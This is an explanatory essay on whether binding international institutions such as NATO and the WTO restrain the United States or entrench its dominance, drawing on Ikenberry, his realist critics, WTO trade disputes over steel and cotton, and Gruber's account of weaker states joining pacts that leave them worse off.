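# Binding institutions as disguised entrenchment of the dominant power

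## What does it mean for a dominant power to bind itself?

A binding institution is a treaty or organisation meant to deter its members, including the strongest, from acting outside agreed rules. The usual example in international relations is NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949. The United States was by far the strongest of the twelve and could have avoided the commitment. Scholars disagree about why it joined. Some hold that a leading state accepts real limits on its power because other states will then follow it willingly. Others hold that the limits are weak and that the institution serves mainly for entrenchment, which means using institutions to make a position of power last longer or reach further than it otherwise would.

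In political science, a hegemon is a state powerful enough to lead in setting the rules for other states. The liberal order is the set of open, rule-based institutions that governments built under American leadership after 1945. "Liberal" here refers to open markets and representative government, not to the left of American politics. Most of the argument about binding concerns this one hegemon and order, which is a small sample for a general theory.

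### The victor's problem

The best-known argument that a dominant power can place real limits on itself is G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000). The book examines the ends of great wars in 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. Such a war destroys the old rules and leaves one state, or a few, with far more power than before, which Ikenberry likens to a windfall. The winner can dominate the others by using its strength to win each dispute over who gets what, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order that they accept.

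That last course is difficult because weaker states have good reason to expect one of the other two. They fear both domination and abandonment, and guarding against one can expose them to the other. A government that begs a stronger ally to keep troops on its soil, for example, makes itself easier for that ally to pressure.

The victor's lead is probably at its peak just after the war and will shrink as other countries rebuild. An order that rests on threats needs constant and expensive enforcement, and it weakens along with the state that makes the threats. Ikenberry argues that the victor does better to use some of its power early to establish rules that will still suit it when it is weaker. He calls this strategic restraint, in which a leading state limits its use of power in return for other states' lasting consent. The leading state hopes for lock-in, the process by which an arrangement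 becomes too difficult to leave or change even after the balance of power has shifted.

### The bargain, step by step

A dominant power binds itself by promising to follow rules about when and how it may use its power, and by passing up gains it could have taken immediately. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) describes this as a trade in which the leader gives up some policy freedom in return for cooperation it does not have to force.

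A bare promise from the strongest state is worth little, so the leader also gives the others a say. Ikenberry calls this "voice opportunities", a phrase that draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an organisation and complaining from inside it. Allies have a voice through the institutions, where they consult before they act, and also through the leader's domestic politics if it is a democracy. Their diplomats can lobby in Washington, for example. A free press and a competing party expose much of what an administration intends, and the separation of powers makes it harder for one president to turn suddenly on an ally.

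In return, the weaker states accept the hegemon's leadership, work within its rules, and refrain from balancing, which means arming or allying against the strongest state. Their restraint is valuable because Kenneth Waltz's theory of the balance of power, the standard one in the field, predicts that they will balance. Waltz reasoned that weaker states should join the weaker side because the stronger side is the one that threatens them.

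Leaving then becomes harder over time. Officials, companies and armies arrange their work around the institution, and a defence ministry that has planned around a joint command for twenty years cannot easily go back to planning alone. Ikenberry borrows the idea of increasing returns, which means that the longer people use an arrangement, the more they gain by staying with it and the less any rival arrangement has to offer. This difficulty keeps in the weaker members, who might otherwise leave once the leader declines. It is also supposed to keep in the leader, who might otherwise leave whenever a rule gets in its way. The theory depends on both effects, but critics doubt the effect on the leader.

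Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it cannot use its term to make sure it never loses again, so the losers can safely accept defeat. Alex Roland, a historian who reviewed *After Victory*, quotes the book's most compact statement of this idea, that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". Winning still brings advantages in such an order, but they are smaller and don't last as long.

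According to Ikenberry, the bargain is easier to make when the gap in power is very large and the parties are democracies. With a large gap, the leader can more easily forgo quick gains, and the weaker states have more to fear from having no agreement. But a large gap also means that nobody can make the leader keep its word. Democracy therefore has to make the leader's promises credible, since outsiders can check a democracy's promises more easily and its leaders find it harder to drop them quietly. He thinks this partly explains why Britain, which had to deal with the Russian tsar and other monarchs in 1815, got less far than the United States did in 1945. He presents the scheme as an ideal type and grants that none of the historical settlements fits it fully.

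In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) later split the exchange between the United States and its partners into two bargains. In what he calls the realist bargain, the United States provides military protection and access to its markets, and its partners provide diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In what he calls the liberal bargain, the partners accept American leadership, and the United States ties itself to them and follows the rules. The realist bargain requires no self-restraint. Decades of allied cooperation therefore do not by themselves show that Washington had bound itself, because protection and market access might have been enough to keep the allies.

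### The settlement of 1945

The United States came out of the Second World War with a greater advantage than any previous victor. Between 1944 and 1951 it took the lead in creating the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank (the "Bretton Woods institutions"), the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. In *The end of liberal international order?*, Ikenberry (2018) says such bodies gave governments permanent places to bargain and tied the United States more closely to its partners, which eased fears of both domination and abandonment.

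The United States made concessions on trade policy. American officials first proposed something close to free trade, but the British and the continental Europeans dreaded another depression and wanted room to manage their own economies. Washington used its money to press for its position, and a 1946 loan agreement required Britain to make the pound convertible into other currencies. Yet Ikenberry finds that the Americans moved far from their original proposals because they preferred an agreement to a deadlock.

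On security, the Europeans feared American departure more than American rule. Oliver Franks, a senior British official, recalled that when Secretary of State George Marshall announced aid for Europe in June 1947, British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin's first thought was that the Americans would not retreat across the ocean as they had after the First World War. NATO also made West German rearmament tolerable to France, since German soldiers would serve inside an alliance that kept American forces in Europe.

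Weaker states were less free to leave than the word "consent" suggests. In the 1950s people speculated that a Social Democrat might win power in West Germany and ask the American troops to leave. Ikenberry reports in a footnote that an Eisenhower administration official joked that the United States would respond by doubling its forces there, though this was never put to the test.

The Cold War makes this case hard to interpret, because a common enemy would have kept the allies together under almost any rules. Ikenberry acknowledges this and therefore treats the 1990s as the better test. Neorealists, who build on Waltz, expected the alliances to lose influence once the Soviet Union was gone, but the alliances kept their influence and NATO took in new members. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, had already attributed this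 to binding institutions and American restraint. The alliances' persistence counts against the view that only the Soviet threat held them together, but it is much weaker evidence of restraint, because an order that entrenched American advantages would also have lasted.

### What the leader gets out of it

Nobody in this debate thinks the United States acted out of charity. Ikenberry calls institutions "mechanisms of political control" and says the American strategy rests on the view that a rule-based order "conserves its power, and extends its influence into the future". Roland quotes *After Victory*, which warns American leaders who chafe at institutional limits that those limits are "precisely what has made American power as durable and acceptable as it is today".

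A dominant power can serve its own interests by accepting restraint, as a made-up case shows. Suppose that a victor can win nine in ten disputes with its neighbours by threats today, but expects to win only five in ten a generation from now. It proposes rules that will settle seven in ten in its favour throughout. Under these rules, it wins two fewer disputes in ten at its peak than it would by threats, and two more in its decline, so its neighbours gain at first and lose later. Someone who studies only the early years will see a strong state holding back, while someone who studies only the later years will see the same rules letting a weaker state keep more than it could win by threats.

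The example leaves out what everyone gains by not fighting over each dispute, and Ikenberry puts great weight on such gains. He argues that the agreements served American interests and benefited a large share of other countries. He also notes a puzzle for weaker states, which might do better to wait and sign later if they expect the hegemon to decline.

Some American officials saw the advantage. In February 1948 George Kennan, then head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote that his country had about half of the world's wealth and 6.3 per cent of its people, and that its task was to devise relationships that would let it "maintain this position of disparity". Ikenberry quotes this memorandum, but it does not explain the whole settlement. By his account, free traders, enthusiasts for the United Nations and military planners each built their own part of the order, and no single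 design guided them. This weakens the claim that there was a master plan. It weakens the charge of entrenchment less, because rules can favour the state that led in writing them whether or not anyone planned the total effect.

Since both sides agree that the leader gains, the dispute is about whom the rules bind, how tightly, and at whose expense.

### Three separate objections

Critics of the liberal order often run together three claims that need different evidence and do not fit together easily.

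The claim that **the rules do not bind the strong state at all** comes mostly from realists, who hold that states live under no higher authority, so power decides what happens between them and institutions have little force of their own. Randall Schweller, a realist political scientist, pressed this objection against *After Victory*. If the hegemon can break a treaty without punishment, the treaty does little more than record its present intentions. Testing the claim requires cases in which a rule stood in the way of something Washington badly wanted. The Iraq War is an obvious candidate, and Ikenberry returned to it in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), which compares the book's arguments with later events.

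**The rules bind the strong state less than they bind the others.** This is called asymmetric binding, in which rules that appear to apply equally limit some parties much more than others. The claim is not confined to one school, and it is compatible with most of Ikenberry's theory. His own history supports part of it. He writes that the United States tried to lock other states into the postwar institutions while "leaving itself as unencumbered as possible", although the institutions inevitably set some limits on it as well. For example, other countries linked their currencies to the dollar, so they had to adjust when Washington chose an inflationary policy, while the United States could run up debts with less pain than another state would have felt. Ikenberry counts this among the hidden supports of American power, and French president Charles de Gaulle complained bitterly about it in the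 1960s.

How tightly the United States was bound also varied by region. In Europe it worked through multilateral bodies, where many members deal with it together. In East Asia it relied on separate treaties with each ally, a pattern Ikenberry calls "hub and spoke" and regards as closer to imperial rule. Anyone who complains that the binding is unequal has to concede that the rules do bind, contrary to the realist objection.

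**The others' wishes are a product of the order.** This claim comes mostly from followers of Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist. They hold, as he did, that a ruling group governs mainly through consent it has helped to form and keeps coercion in reserve. Gramsci called such rule "hegemony", which means something different in most writing about hegemons.

Ikenberry writes that the United States dominates world politics partly by "providing the language, ideas, and institutional frameworks" on which much of the world relies, and he treats this as a source of the order's stability. A Gramscian would treat it as a reason to distrust his best evidence, which is that allies agreed to American leadership and often asked for more of it. If living within the order shaped what their governments wanted, their requests do not show that the terms were fair. This objection is weaker for Bevin's relief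 in 1947, which the order could hardly have produced, since NATO did not yet exist and the Bretton Woods institutions had barely begun to work. It is stronger for the contentment of allied governments in the 1990s, after two generations within the order.

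## Can rules hold back the state that wrote them?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, raised the realist objection to *After Victory* that institutions cannot be "both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". If an institution is a tool of the strong states that built it, it can use their power to bind weaker members but will not bind the strong states themselves. If it is independent of them, it can judge them freely but has no means of making them obey.

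A village where one landowner pays the only constable has the same problem. The constable will evict tenants but will not arrest the landowner, and a constable hired by the tenants would lack the men to make the arrest. But the dilemma neglects that the tenants could hurt the landowner without any constable if they all withheld their rent.

### Why realists expect the strong state to go free

Schweller still had to explain why America's allies stayed with it after the Soviet collapse. He argued that the other industrial democracies trusted the United States, which had little history of conquest, and would have trusted it without binding institutions. On this view, NATO lasted because of the peace among its members and did not create that peace.

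In 2002, *International Security* published *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange on this point among Jervis, Nau and Schweller. Henry Nau found it odd that Schweller, a realist who holds that great powers expand when they can, would explain American restraint by good intentions rather than power. Schweller replied that there had been little restraint to explain. Since the Cold War, the United States had enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf, the Balkans and Afghanistan, which he did not consider the record of "a bound hegemon".

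John Mearsheimer had gone further in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He argued that great powers build institutions to serve their own interests, and that these institutions reflect the distribution of power and have almost no effect of their own. In *Rise and Fall of the Liberal International Order* (2018), he described the American-led Cold War order as neither international nor liberal, because it covered mainly the West and rested on realist foundations.

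In reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states spend so much on expanding institutions if institutions do not matter. Mearsheimer's explanation was that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a friendlier theory, which would mean they had made the same expensive mistake for decades. The question weakens the claim that institutions do nothing, but it is a weaker objection to Schweller's argument, since a strong state would gladly pay for a tool that binds others.

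Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepts that institutions matter and thinks Mearsheimer overstated his case. His *A Flawed Framework* (2019) makes the narrower claim that a powerful state cannot bind itself when the stakes are high. Breaking an agreement harms such a state because other states trust it less afterwards, and a norm it has weakened may no longer restrain its rivals. But when it is ready to fight a major war or start what Glaser calls a "crippling trade war", the gains from acting can far outweigh that harm. Governments also give more weight to a benefit now than to an equal loss in ten years.

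Weak states most need the binding to hold in these cases. An ally wants to know whether the United States would abandon it or turn on it in a crisis, and it can learn little about either from years of punctual consultation over smaller matters.

Schweller had listed occasions when Washington overrode its allies. Eisenhower refused to back Britain and France over Suez, Kennedy adopted a nuclear strategy that the allies opposed, and Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan. Glaser considers these cases important but thinks they miss Ikenberry's central argument, which is about protecting weaker states from the dominant power itself. He prefers the example of West Germany. Britain and France feared a German recovery after 1945 and could have tried to contain Germany within a purely European institution, as George Kennan and some other US officials wanted. Britain and France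 did not think such an institution would be enough, so they asked for American power instead.

The German example shows that two experienced governments would not rely on binding alone for their safety. It is weaker evidence about the United States, which they feared much less than they feared Germany. Glaser argues that they were willing to join NATO because the Soviet threat was greater than any risk from Washington and because they believed American intentions were benign.

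Patrick Porter states the realist view most bluntly in a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writing that the United States "did not bind itself with the rules of the system". Some of his evidence concerns rules it never accepted. He quotes Michael Ignatieff, once an advocate of American empire, who granted that an imperial power lays down the rules it wants and exempts itself from others, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court. A state that stays out of a treaty hasn't broken it, so a count of broken promises will understate how free a strong state is, because a strong state has more say over which promises it makes.

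### Effects that come before the decision

In his exchange with Schweller, Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, conceded that an institution will not stop the leaders of a major power when they decide that their interests call for breaking the rules. He thought institutions have more important effects earlier, over the years in which they shape what those leaders want and have available.

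Part of this is habit, since officials used to working through an institution keep doing so when new problems arise. Institutions also gain supporters among civil servants, interest groups and the public, who press decision-makers to keep them. Jervis expected both habit and this pressure to give way when leaders have strong convictions about a crucial issue.

Jervis's argument about capabilities is harder for a realist to dismiss, because it does not require anyone to feel obliged. Leaders in a crisis can use only the tools they have, and earlier choices may have limited those tools. He draws on Jeffrey Legro's study of chemical weapons in the Second World War. Military officers in Britain, Germany and the United States disliked these weapons and neglected them between the wars, which made them much less attractive to political leaders once the fighting began. His international example is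 West Germany, which went without nuclear weapons in large part because NATO met many of its needs for security and status.

But West Germany was a weaker member, and Jervis himself says the policy was essentially American. Glaser adds that Washington at times threatened to cut its forces or abandon the alliance to keep its allies from getting nuclear weapons. Although the case is good evidence that an institution can limit what a state is able to do, it is poor evidence that NATO limited the United States.

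Jervis put most weight on slow changes in what leaders want and think possible. Even Soviet leaders were open to such changes. In December 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologue, argued against sending troops into Poland because Moscow had done so much work for peace that it could no longer change its position. Jervis thought that America's view of Europe, and its willingness to keep troops there, had also grown out of past cooperation. But he judged that the power and insularity of the United States let it resist much of this influence, which he gave as a reason why Schweller is "more convincing than Ikenberry". Jervis's mechanisms are therefore weakest in the United States, the state whose restraint matters most to Ikenberry's argument.

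Jervis also wondered what relations between the United States and Western Europe would be like if NATO had never existed. Historians disagree about how much difference NATO made. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *The Rules-Based International Order* that institutions mattered much less than many writers believe and could even be destabilising. He attributes the Cold War peace to an understanding that the West eventually reached with the Soviet Union.

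### Schweller's test

Schweller objected that almost nothing could refute Jervis's argument. If a critic points to a state that broke the rules, Jervis can reply that violations would have been more common without the institution. Schweller therefore proposed a test based on change over time.

Schweller's realist prediction comes from Robert Gilpin, who held that the winner of a great war builds institutions to advance its interests. These institutions work best just after the war, when the winner is strong enough to enforce them, and weaken as rivals catch up. Jervis holds that habits and expectations build up with use, so member states should depart from the rules less often over time, even as the hegemon declines. Schweller would treat that pattern as evidence for Jervis. If departures become more frequent while the hegemon is clearly in decline, he would conclude that the long-run effects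 of institutions are slight or merely reflect the power behind them. Compliance while the hegemon is at its height can't help decide between the two views, since both men expect it.

The test is difficult to run because it requires counting the departures and deciding when the decline began. Trade is a good place to try it because a public body has ruled on who broke which rule. Most trade disputes have far lower stakes than war, so the trade record can show whether rules ever hold back a strong state, but it cannot settle Glaser's point about the cases that matter most.

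### How a trade ruling gets its force

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 and took over the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. Jervis used the two as an example of an institution strengthening itself. GATT lowered tariffs, the extra trade increased domestic support for more trade, and governments got used to a mild form of adjudication, which prepared the way for the stronger WTO.

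In a WTO dispute, the complaining government first asks the other side for consultations. If these fail, a panel hears the case, and the loser may appeal to a standing court called the Appellate Body. The member states then adopt the ruling unless all of them object, so the loser cannot block it alone, as it could under GATT. If the loser does not comply, the winner may ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods up to a value that arbitrators set. The WTO has no police and collects no fines, so enforcement depends on the other members' willingness to close their own markets to the loser.

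### The steel tariffs of 2002

The United States opened an investigation into steel imports in June 2001 (Patterson 2003, *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*). On 20 March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed "safeguards", temporary barriers that a government may use when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. They were higher tariffs on most of the products and a quota-based tariff on steel slabs. He exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan.

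Eight WTO members brought complaints: the European Communities (the European Union's legal name in trade matters), Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Norway, New Zealand and Brazil. In July 2003 a panel found that each measure failed at least one legal condition. The United States had to show, among other things, that imports had risen because of unforeseen developments, that they had caused the injury, and that the tariffs covered the same imports it blamed for the injury. On 10 November 2003 the Appellate Body reversed some of the panel's reasoning on two of the ten measures but found all ten unlawful, and Bush ended them on 4 December. The Office of the United States Trade Representative published a chronology of the case, *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*.

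The European Union had threatened to retaliate with extra tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including Florida citrus and other goods from politically important states. It planned to start within days of the WTO's formal adoption of the ruling, which came on 10 December. Bush withdrew the safeguards on 4 December, saying that they had achieved their purpose and that economic conditions had changed. He also had a domestic reason to stop, because American manufacturers that bought steel had complained about the price. USTR's chronology does not mention the EU's threat, but the dates fit well with it having influenced him.

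The ruling strengthened the threat of retaliation. Under the WTO's safeguards agreement, other countries generally have to wait three years before retaliating against a lawful safeguard that responds to a real rise in imports. The adverse ruling removed that wait. It also gave eight governments a shared legal finding and made it harder for Washington to treat European tariffs as an attack that called for tariffs in return.

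Still, the unlawful tariffs stayed in place for more than twenty months. WTO remedies do not cover past harm, so the United States did not have to compensate anyone for that period. A government can therefore protect its steelmakers for a year or two with little penalty, provided it stops in time.

### Paying Brazil for the right to go on

In 2002 Brazil, a major cotton exporter, brought a complaint against American cotton subsidies, arguing that they pushed down the world price. The case lasted twelve years. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, has described what followed.

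In September 2004 a panel ruled that several subsidies tied to the cotton price were harming Brazil, and that certain export subsidies were illegal outright. It gave the United States until July 2005 to withdraw the illegal ones and until September 2005 to deal with the others. The United States complied late and only in part. In August 2006 Congress ended the "Step 2" programme, which had paid users and exporters of American cotton nearly $3.9 billion since 1991. Other support for cotton growers continued, and a second panel ruled in December 2007 that the United States had still not complied. Congress abolished two export credit schemes in 2008.

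Brazil had asked for the right to retaliate against $3 billion of trade. The arbitrators allowed much less, under formulas that varied from year to year. In December 2009 Brazil announced retaliation of up to $829.3 million for the coming year. Tariffs on American goods would have raised costs for Brazil's own factories and prices for its own consumers, so the arbitrators let it take $268.3 million of that sum in other ways, such as suspending protection for American patents and copyrights.

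The two governments reached an interim deal in April 2010, the month the retaliation was due to begin. The United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton sector, and Brazil held off retaliating. The annual payment was less than a fifth of the retaliation Brazil had announced. American taxpayers were now supporting cotton growers in both countries. Some members of the House of Representatives tried to stop the payments in 2011 and failed. The Department of Agriculture stopped them in October 2013, by which time they totaled nearly $496 million.

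One episode shows that the American officials were aiming to lower the penalty without shrinking the export guarantee programme. The formula for Brazil's retaliation gave heavy weight to loans that Brazilian banks made with American guarantees. In 2010 the Department of Agriculture shut Brazilian banks out of the programme and disqualified Brazil as a destination for other banks' guaranteed loans. Brazil's permitted retaliation fell, although total use of the programme had risen since 2008.

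The final settlement came on 1 October 2014. USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014) announced a last payment of $300 million, which brought the total to almost $800 million. In return, Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to bring new cases against American cotton support while that year's farm law was in force. The settlement also tightened the rules on export credit. The farm law had removed cotton from the main price and income programmes and put growers on a form of subsidised insurance.

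Crawford, in *U.S., Brazil Cotton Agreement Protects Trade*, gives a congressman's account of how this came about. His committee worked closely with the National Cotton Council, the industry's lobby, on a programme that would protect growers and weaken Brazil's legal case. The account is partisan, but it describes real influence, because legislators designed a subsidy around a foreign complaint. That influence did not last long. In February 2018 Congress let cotton growers back into the main price-support programmes under the heading of "seed cotton".

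### Did the rule do the work, or the threat?

In both disputes the United States acted when retaliation was close. It had known since 2004 that its cotton subsidies broke the rules, and it agreed to pay in the month when it would otherwise have lost trade. In their exchange, Schweller quoted an earlier essay in which Jervis argued that handing money to a robber is not taking part in a regime, however often it happens, because immediate self-interest explains it. By that standard, giving in to a tariff threat hardly counts as obeying a rule.

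Brazil asked to retaliate by $3 billion, but it could not set the amount itself, and arbitrators allowed only a fraction of that. The rules determined who could retaliate, when and by how much, so they exposed the United States to retaliation but also limited its size.

The WTO's rules could not make up for a complainant's lack of market power. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate for $21 million a year. Extra tariffs would mostly have hurt its own consumers, so it had much less to threaten with than Brazil, which had also won a ruling. More than a decade later the United States had neither opened its market nor settled.

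Retaliation without a ruling has also had mixed results. In March 2018 President Donald Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imported steel, citing national security. The European Union retaliated within months, before any panel had reported, but Washington kept the tariff on European steel until a deal in late 2021 replaced it with quotas. The ruling in 2003 may therefore have had an effect that the threat of retaliation alone would not have had. Or Trump may have cared more about steel than Bush did. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

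Governments usually obey WTO rulings in the end, but rich complainants are better placed to get an early concession. Bruce Wilson, then a senior legal official at the WTO, reviewed the rulings up to early 2007 in *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings*. About nine in ten had found at least one violation, and in most of those cases the losing government had already complied. Wilson counted governments that gave way after years of delay as having complied, and he left out violations that nobody challenged. In *Developing Countries and GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (2003), Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt compared outcomes before and after the stronger WTO procedure was introduced in 1995. They found that rich complainants had gained more from it than poor ones had, and that much of the gap arose in settlements before any ruling.

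### The court without judges

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and members are appointed by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment. The Trump administration blocked every appointment, on the ground that the judges had exceeded their powers, often to the disadvantage of the United States. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. A government that loses before a WTO panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. The United States did this after panels ruled against its 2018 steel tariffs in December 2022. In 2025 it raised tariffs on nearly all its trading partners above the ceilings it had accepted in the WTO.

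On Schweller's test, this part of the record favours the realists. The United States mostly gave way, though slowly, when no other economy came near it, and it disabled the court as China was catching up. But this support is limited because the test requires the United States to be in decline, which people still dispute, and because domestic politics could also explain the change. Many American voters had come to blame trade for lost jobs, and they might have done so even if China had not risen as a power.

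The same events challenge the dilemma he began with. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States too often to have been its tool, and it was more than a nuisance, since two administrations thought it worth shutting down. For about two decades its rulings had force because other members could restrict access to their markets, which the dilemma leaves out. That threat was enough to end the steel tariffs early and to reshape a cotton programme for a few years. It could not protect the court once the United States objected to the court itself, and it would not have restrained the United States on matters of war. In March 2003, nine months before he gave up the steel tariffs, Bush invaded Iraq without the explicit approval of the United Nations Security Council.

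Jervis's mechanisms look stronger among the other WTO members. In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up a substitute appeal procedure for disputes among themselves, and Japan joined in 2023. They had grown used to having a court and kept one going without a hegemon forcing them to. The United States had led the writing of the rules they still follow, but it no longer allows the WTO's court to enforce those rules against it.

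## Why would weaker states sign rules that leave them worse off?

In April 1994, more than a hundred governments signed the agreements that created the WTO, and none faced a threat of invasion for staying out. Each signatory seems to have expected to gain, since a government that expected to lose could have refused. Much of the scholarship on international institutions depends on this inference. Lloyd Gruber's *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (1999) links it above all to Robert Keohane, who had also argued against Mearsheimer that institutions matter. Ikenberry relies on it too when he treats the allies' consent as evidence for his theory.

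### Power decides which agreement

In 1991 Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford University, pointed out that states can all gain from an agreement and still disagree about its terms. Suppose two countries broadcast on the same radio frequencies, so that each drowns out the other and both get nothing. Any division of the frequencies would help both, but one might be worth 8 to the first country and 3 to the second, while another is worth 3 to the first and 8 to the second. The countries would disagree about which division to choose, though neither would want to go back to the interference once they had settled on one. Economists say that both divisions lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements under which nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Krasner complained that scholars had studied how states reach the frontier but neglected where on it they end up,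 which depends mostly on power.

A strong state can decide who takes part in the bargaining, move first so that the others have to adapt, or link the issue to threats and rewards elsewhere. Krasner took his cases from communications. The United States could photograph other countries from satellites without their consent, and governments that wanted a right to refuse had nothing to withhold in return. He found that no agreed regime emerged there. With radio, the early practice of giving frequencies to whoever used them first suited the rich countries. But even a poor country can disrupt a frequency for everyone in range, and poorer countries also had votes in the International Telecommunication Union, so they eventually got some of the rules changed.

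In the radio example, the weaker side gains, though it gets a poor share of the benefits. If every unequal institution worked this way, critics could object to the terms but would have to admit that weak states were better off with the institution than before it.

### Go-it-alone power

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber argues that some states join voluntary institutions even though they end up worse off than before the institutions existed. They join because other states have what he calls go-it-alone power, the ability to proceed without them and thereby remove the status quo that the weaker states preferred.

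Imagine three states, two strong and one weak, that each get 10 from the existing arrangement. The strong states are considering a pact.

| | Each strong state | Weak state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Pact without the weak state | 13 | 4 | 30 |
| Pact with the weak state | 15 | 6 | 36 |

Suppose a weak state has a payoff of 10 before any pact exists. It would like to keep that payoff but can't, because the strong states do better with a pact whether or not the weak state joins, so they will form one anyway. Once they do, the weak state gets 6 if it joins and 4 if it stays out. It therefore joins voluntarily, even though it ends up 4 points worse off than before the pact.

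The pact raises the total, so anyone who judges it only by the total would approve of it. The strong states gain 10 between them. They could give the weak state 4 to make up its loss and still be 6 ahead, but they have no reason to, since it will join without the payment.

All of this depends on the strong states being able to profit without the weak state. If a pact that excluded it gave them only 9 each, they wouldn't go ahead, and the weak state could refuse any offer below 10. A weak state is therefore in a much better position when the others need its cooperation than when they merely find it useful.

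Once the pact has formed, this weak state is hard to tell from a contented one. It applies to join, perhaps urgently, and stays because leaving would reduce its payoff to 4. To tell the two apart, an observer has to find out whether the government was content with the old arrangement before the pact, and whether it became interested in joining only after the others had gone ahead.

### Mexico, Italy and Britain

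Gruber's North American case begins with the free trade agreement between Canada and the United States, which took effect in 1989. Mexico had long avoided free trade with the United States. Once Canadian goods could enter the American market duty-free, Mexican exporters were at a disadvantage, and companies choosing where to build factories for American customers had a new reason to prefer Ontario. In 1990 President Carlos Salinas asked Washington for a trade agreement too, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) came into force in 1994. On Gruber's reading, Mexico's leaders would have preferred the situation before the Canadian deal, but joined NAFTA because they could no longer return to it.

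The timing also fits another explanation. Mexico began cutting its own tariffs in the mid-1980s and joined GATT in 1986, before there was any Canadian agreement to fear. Salinas wanted foreign investment, and a treaty with the United States would make it harder for a later president to undo his reforms. NAFTA may have been a gain for him even if it was a loss for Mexican maize farmers who now had to compete with farmers in Iowa. *Widening Scholarly Horizons*, a Harvard paper on the study of Mexican foreign policy, similarly finds that explanations based on states and their relative power worked well up to the 1980s but were insufficient afterwards. Gruber assumes that Mexico has one score, but it is not obvious whose gains and losses that score should reflect.

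Gruber's European case is the European Monetary System, which from 1979 limited how far members' currencies could move against each other. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999), he argues that Italy and Britain, unlike their partners, "cooperated simply to avoid being left behind". He thinks they would never have joined if they could have kept the earlier situation.

Such a system is harder on members with weak currencies. When a currency falls towards its limit, its central bank has to buy it with foreign reserves, which can run out. The strong currency's central bank only has to sell its own money, which it can create without limit. The weak-currency country must therefore soon raise interest rates or cut spending, while the strong-currency country can wait. Kaelberer, in *Money and Power in Europe*, argues that this let strong-currency countries, Germany above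 all, shape the rules in their own favour and refuse to compromise over who had to adjust.

Britain's later history fits poorly with Gruber's argument. Britain stayed out of the exchange-rate mechanism, the binding part of the system, until October 1990. Currency traders forced it out again in September 1992, and its economy then grew steadily for years, so being left behind was bearable. A government can sign because it overestimates the harm of staying out, a mistake that go-it-alone power encourages but does not fully explain.

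The monetary stability that Italy and Britain would have preferred may already have been disappearing for reasons that had little to do with France or Germany. *Systemic Conflict and Regional Monetary Integration* traces European monetary cooperation to American policy. European governments strengthened their cooperation after each of the seven episodes it examines in which the United States disrupted the international monetary system, and relaxed it during the four periods in which the United States helped to stabilise that system. If this account is right, the European monetary system may have left Italy and Britain better off than they would have been without it.

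### How the Uruguay Round closed

The Uruguay Round, the 1986–1994 trade negotiation that produced the WTO, is a stronger case than either of these because the status quo was deliberately removed by a legal step.

On paper, weaker states had a good position under the old GATT. Each member had one vote. The treaty provided for majority decisions, but members seldom voted. *The Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson 1994) describes how, from 1959, the chairman would take the sense of the meeting instead. A proposal passed if no member maintained an objection, so Jamaica had the same formal power to block one as the United States.

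Poorer members also benefited from most-favoured-nation treatment, which obliges each member to give all the others the lowest tariff it gives any of them. When the United States and Europe cut tariffs for each other, Jamaican exporters paid the lower rate too. Richard Steinberg's *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009) explains that the large economies had little interest in small markets and let most developing countries keep their own barriers. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, governments negotiated separate agreements on matters such as subsidies and product standards, and each government could choose which to sign. Most developing countries refused several.

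By the 1980s this arrangement no longer suited Washington. The American trade deficit had grown, and American industries wanted other countries to open their service markets and protect foreign patents. The ministers who launched the new round in 1986 declared that its results would be a "single undertaking". Patterson and Patterson take this to mean that governments had to accept all the results or none. Other governments understood it more narrowly. In a news report from Geneva, *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, Chakravarthi Raghavan (1990) noted that the phrase appeared only in the declaration's section on trade in goods. India had put on record its view that the talks on goods and services shared only a timetable. Some developing-country diplomats, who had taken little part in the talks on new subjects, said privately that they would simply not sign the results.

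Raghavan was reporting on two unofficial papers whose proposals would have removed this option. The United States proposed to fold GATT and all the new agreements into a successor treaty. The European Community thought it unwise to raise this so early and preferred a single protocol under which accepting any part meant accepting almost all of it. The Community added in its paper that if too few countries agreed, it could return to the idea of withdrawing from GATT and use it as "a leverage".

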